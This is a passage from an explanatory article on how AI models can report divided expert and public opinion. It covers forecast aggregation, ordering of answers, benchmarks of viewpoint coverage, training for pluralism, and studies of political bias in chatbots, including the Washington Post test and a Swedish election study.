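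If 90% of scientists think genetically modified food is safe and 10% don't, writing "Scientists are divided over whether it's safe" would be literally true but would create false balance. Writing "There is a 90% chance that it's safe" would also be a mistake, because it treats the share of scientists who agree as the probability that they're right.

### What to put first

The volcano answer starts with the disagreement and ends with a number, while the food answer starts with a verdict and then describes who disagrees. Both are layered, so a reader can stop early or read on for more detail.

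For yes-or-no questions, the forecasting site Metaculus shows the median of the crowd's forecasts as the headline figure, with a histogram of the individual forecasts. For the volcano panel, the headline would be 20%, and the histogram would have a bar far to the right for the expert who said 90%. For the earlier group of ten experts who split between 5% and 95%, the headline would be 50%, but the histogram would have no bar there, so readers could see that none of the experts held that view.

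A histogram doesn't show people's reasons, though, and many people only read the headline, so the first sentence shouldn't mislead someone who stops there. "About 35%, but the five experts range from 5% to 90%" is only a few words longer than the bare number. Including the range matters even more when an assistant speaks its answer, because the listener can't look at a chart.

An assistant can reasonably put the verdict first when somebody has to act on a forecast or when a question has strong scientific agreement. In a dispute about values, it should put the spread first and often give no verdict. Xu and colleagues found that an AI summary at the top of a search page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, so a verdict in the first line may influence readers before they see any of the arguments.

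### One word, or no reader at all

Some users ask for a one-word answer. On the safety of genetically modified food, "yes" is a fair answer. For the volcano, "35%" is as short as a word and more useful than "maybe", though "disputed" is better if the user wants to know what experts think. For the car-free streets, the assistant can say "divided", or "divided (50/30/20)" if the user will accept a slightly longer answer. If the user wants the assistant's own choice, the assistant should make clear that the word is its own opinion, not the residents'.

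An automated agent has a harder problem, because it may have to act without anyone reading an answer. Suppose an agent manages a farm near the volcano and can spend €24,000 on ten-year insurance that pays €200,000 if there is an eruption. On average, the policy is worth buying if the chance of an eruption is above 12%. The panel's median is 20%, its logarithmic pool is 30% and its linear pool is 35%, all above that threshold, so the agent can buy the policy even though two of the five experts gave figures below 12%.

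If the policy costs €50,000, the threshold is 25%. Both pools still favour buying, but the median doesn't, so the decision depends on a choice of formula that the farmer has probably never thought about. The agent should ask the farmer, or wait if a delay would do little harm. When the agent passes its figure to another program, it should include the five original forecasts, their date and the formula, so that the other program doesn't treat an average as an expert's opinion or adjust it a second time.

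None of this works for disputes about values. An agent filling in a council's consultation on car-free streets for its user shouldn't enter the most common answer among residents. The council wants to know what this user thinks, and the agent can find that out only by asking the user.

### Testing whether an answer covers the range of views

To test coverage, researchers need a list of the views people hold and a way to tell whether an answer includes each one. Poole-Dayan and colleagues collected both from the same people to build a benchmark called OvertonBench. They recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant answered three of 60 questions by writing a short statement of their view, and voted on at least ten statements by others. Participants also read eight models' answers to each question and rated from 1 to 5 how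 well each answer represented their perspective.

An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group rates the answer at least 4 on average, and a model's score is the share of viewpoints its answers cover, averaged over the questions. With this method, the researchers don't have to decide in advance what the viewpoints are.

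As the first section reported, the models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. A model that satisfied exactly one group on every question would score 0.17. Counting a viewpoint as covered when any of the eight models covers it raises the score only to 0.69, so asking several assistants would still leave out many views. When larger groups count for more, seven of the eight models scored below 0.52, the score for satisfying only the largest group each time. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because people in a large group disagree more about whether an answer represents them, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach.

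The groups were also small. Each of the 1,208 participants answered three questions, so only about 60 answered any one question. In the gun control example, the 5% of participants who held the mixed position would be about three people, and one of them could decide whether a model had covered it.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with an earlier study in which people judged how politically slanted models' answers were. Across the seven models and 15 questions that appeared in both, models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem less neutral (a correlation of −0.41). OpenAI's o4-mini had the best coverage here, yet the earlier study ranked it second most slanted. This makes sense, since a bland, centrist answer could seem neutral while representing few people. But with only seven models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.9 to +0.5. The result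 is a good reason to measure coverage as well as approval from both sides, which is what the test of maximum equal approval uses, but it doesn't show that developers have to sacrifice one for the other.

Because human ratings are slow and expensive, the benchmark also has an automated version, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro predicts each person's ratings from their written view and their ratings of other answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Using the average of the person's other ratings was nearly as accurate, with an error of 0.70. Most models' overall scores were close to those from human ratings, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 0.23 to 0.33, which moved it from seventh place to first. A developer could use the automated version to compare drafts of a model but should check the final draft with human ratings.

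Coverage alone is also easy to inflate. If residents hold three positions on car-free streets, an assistant could list 20 positions, including those three, and reach 100% coverage even though residents hold only 15% of the positions listed. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a diverse answer can include views that the relevant population doesn't support, so a test of coverage also needs evidence that people in that population hold the views listed.

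Models may make this mistake by accident. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark that combines structured debates from the website Kialo with Reddit discussions, found that leading models overestimate how many viewpoints a discussion contains and misread concessions, such as "a ban would hurt some shops, but it's worth it". A model that counts this as two viewpoints will describe the dispute as more complicated than it is.

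*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) introduces PluralEval, which takes its list of views from about 1,200 Reddit threads. It breaks the comments into single claims, groups claims that mean the same thing, and checks how many of the resulting views a model's answer contains. Its most useful finding for everyday assistants is that answers cover fewer of these views when users reveal what they believe. Someone who writes "I think the car ban is a terrible idea, what do people say about it?" may therefore get a narrower range of views than someone who just asks what people say.

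A reviewer objected that PluralEval mostly measures whether a view is present, not how many people hold it, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit. They did test separately whether models could rank views by popularity, and the models did poorly. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* offers a way to compare a model's answers with the whole distribution of human responses, without a fixed list of opinions or groups.

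### Training a model to cover several views

Developers can also train for coverage directly. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small open models to list several perspectives on a situation and then summarize them. The model wrote a group of answers to each prompt, and a program scored them. An answer earned points for the share of reference perspectives it matched, for not repeating itself, and for following the right format. The program matched each perspective in the answer with at most one reference perspective, so the model couldn't get credit twice for the same idea.

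A model with 3 billion parameters scored an average of 16.6 on an automated test of coverage with an ordinary prompt, 27.2 with a prompt that asked for several perspectives, and 46.7 after training. The trained model also scored higher than a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. The gain from the better prompt shows that users can get part of the benefit by asking for several views.

However, a machine wrote the reference perspectives and people reviewed them, so a high score doesn't mean the answer covers what a real population thinks. The reward also doesn't penalize a distinct perspective that matches nothing on the reference list, and it gives no points for saying how common a view is. A model trained this way might learn to list extra views to raise the chance of a match. Fu and colleagues also tested their models on OvertonBench, but they changed the AI judge's prompt, so their scores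 aren't directly comparable with the human results above.

### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six leading models political questions and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave both sides in the other 93%.

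The models had to answer in at most 30 words, at the reading level of a 14- or 15-year-old. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay critical of the study, repeated the test with two of the models and removed these conditions step by step. The table gives the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | about 80% | 38.0% |
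| Same, without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row covers only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This excludes questions on which one of the positions had little support even in its own party, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources.

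These results show how much balance an answer can lose when it has to be brief. But Gemini usually included both sides in 30 words, so the limit makes balance harder without making it impossible. Gemini was also the only model to offer an argument for conquering territory. The Post's method counts that as balance, although it could equally be false balance.

An answer can mention both sides and still favor one. In the essay's stricter grading of the answers in the last row, done by other AI models, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. So the Post probably exaggerated how often users get one-sided answers, but it was right that GPT-5.5 leans left.

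OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This doesn't contradict the Post's 80%, because most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. Neither figure measures how often a user with a political question gets an answer that describes opinion accurately. The Post's test can't measure this even for its own questions, because an answer that gave both sides would pass even if it left out that 90% of people support one of them.

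### The Chalmers study of Sweden's election

A much larger test used writing tasks instead of direct questions. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, combined 107 policy proposals with 77 tasks, such as writing a speech or a social media post. They worded each prompt in neutral, positive and negative ways and gave every version to six models, for 148,302 attempts. Another AI model then judged whether each text supported the proposal, opposed it or was neutral. The researchers planned to have two people check 540 of these judgements but hadn't finished doing so.

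On neutral prompts, most of GPT's texts were neutral for 77 of the 107 proposals, and most of Grok's were entirely supportive for 50. No model mostly opposed any proposal, probably more because of the prompts than the models' politics. The paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", so a writer following it will naturally argue for the euro.

The results on gender also suggest that the models tended to support whatever the prompt proposed. On a scale from −2 (opposed) to +2 (supportive), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the law that lets people change their legal gender, though few voters would support both. Grok took the conservative side on both, scoring −0.46 and +1.92, and was also more conservative than the others on migration and crime.

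An average near the middle can hide one-sided texts that cancel out, so the headline of Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) may be less reassuring than it sounds. In the study it announced, Grok's average of −0.46 on a third legal gender came from 12 texts in favour, 25 neutral ones and 37 against, along with three refusals. A user who asked for one text could have received any of these.

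Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but the differences between parties weren't statistically significant. A party can also seem close to a model just because the party avoids strong answers. Parties could only agree or disagree, either mildly (±1) or completely (±2), so a model that wrote only neutral text would be 1 point away from a party with mild positions and 2 points away from one with strong positions.

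The study is good evidence of which way models lean when someone asks for help with a text, and that they nearly always argue against a proposal when the prompt asks them to. It didn't test whether the texts described the range of Swedish opinion. A "neutral" text could carefully describe three positions or be an unclear paragraph about none of them. Each prompt also started a new conversation with an unknown user, and Chalmers University of Technology says the researchers want to study what happens when a chatbot has a user's history. Since PluralEval found that coverage falls once a model has information about a user's beliefs, regular users may get more one-sided texts than this study found.
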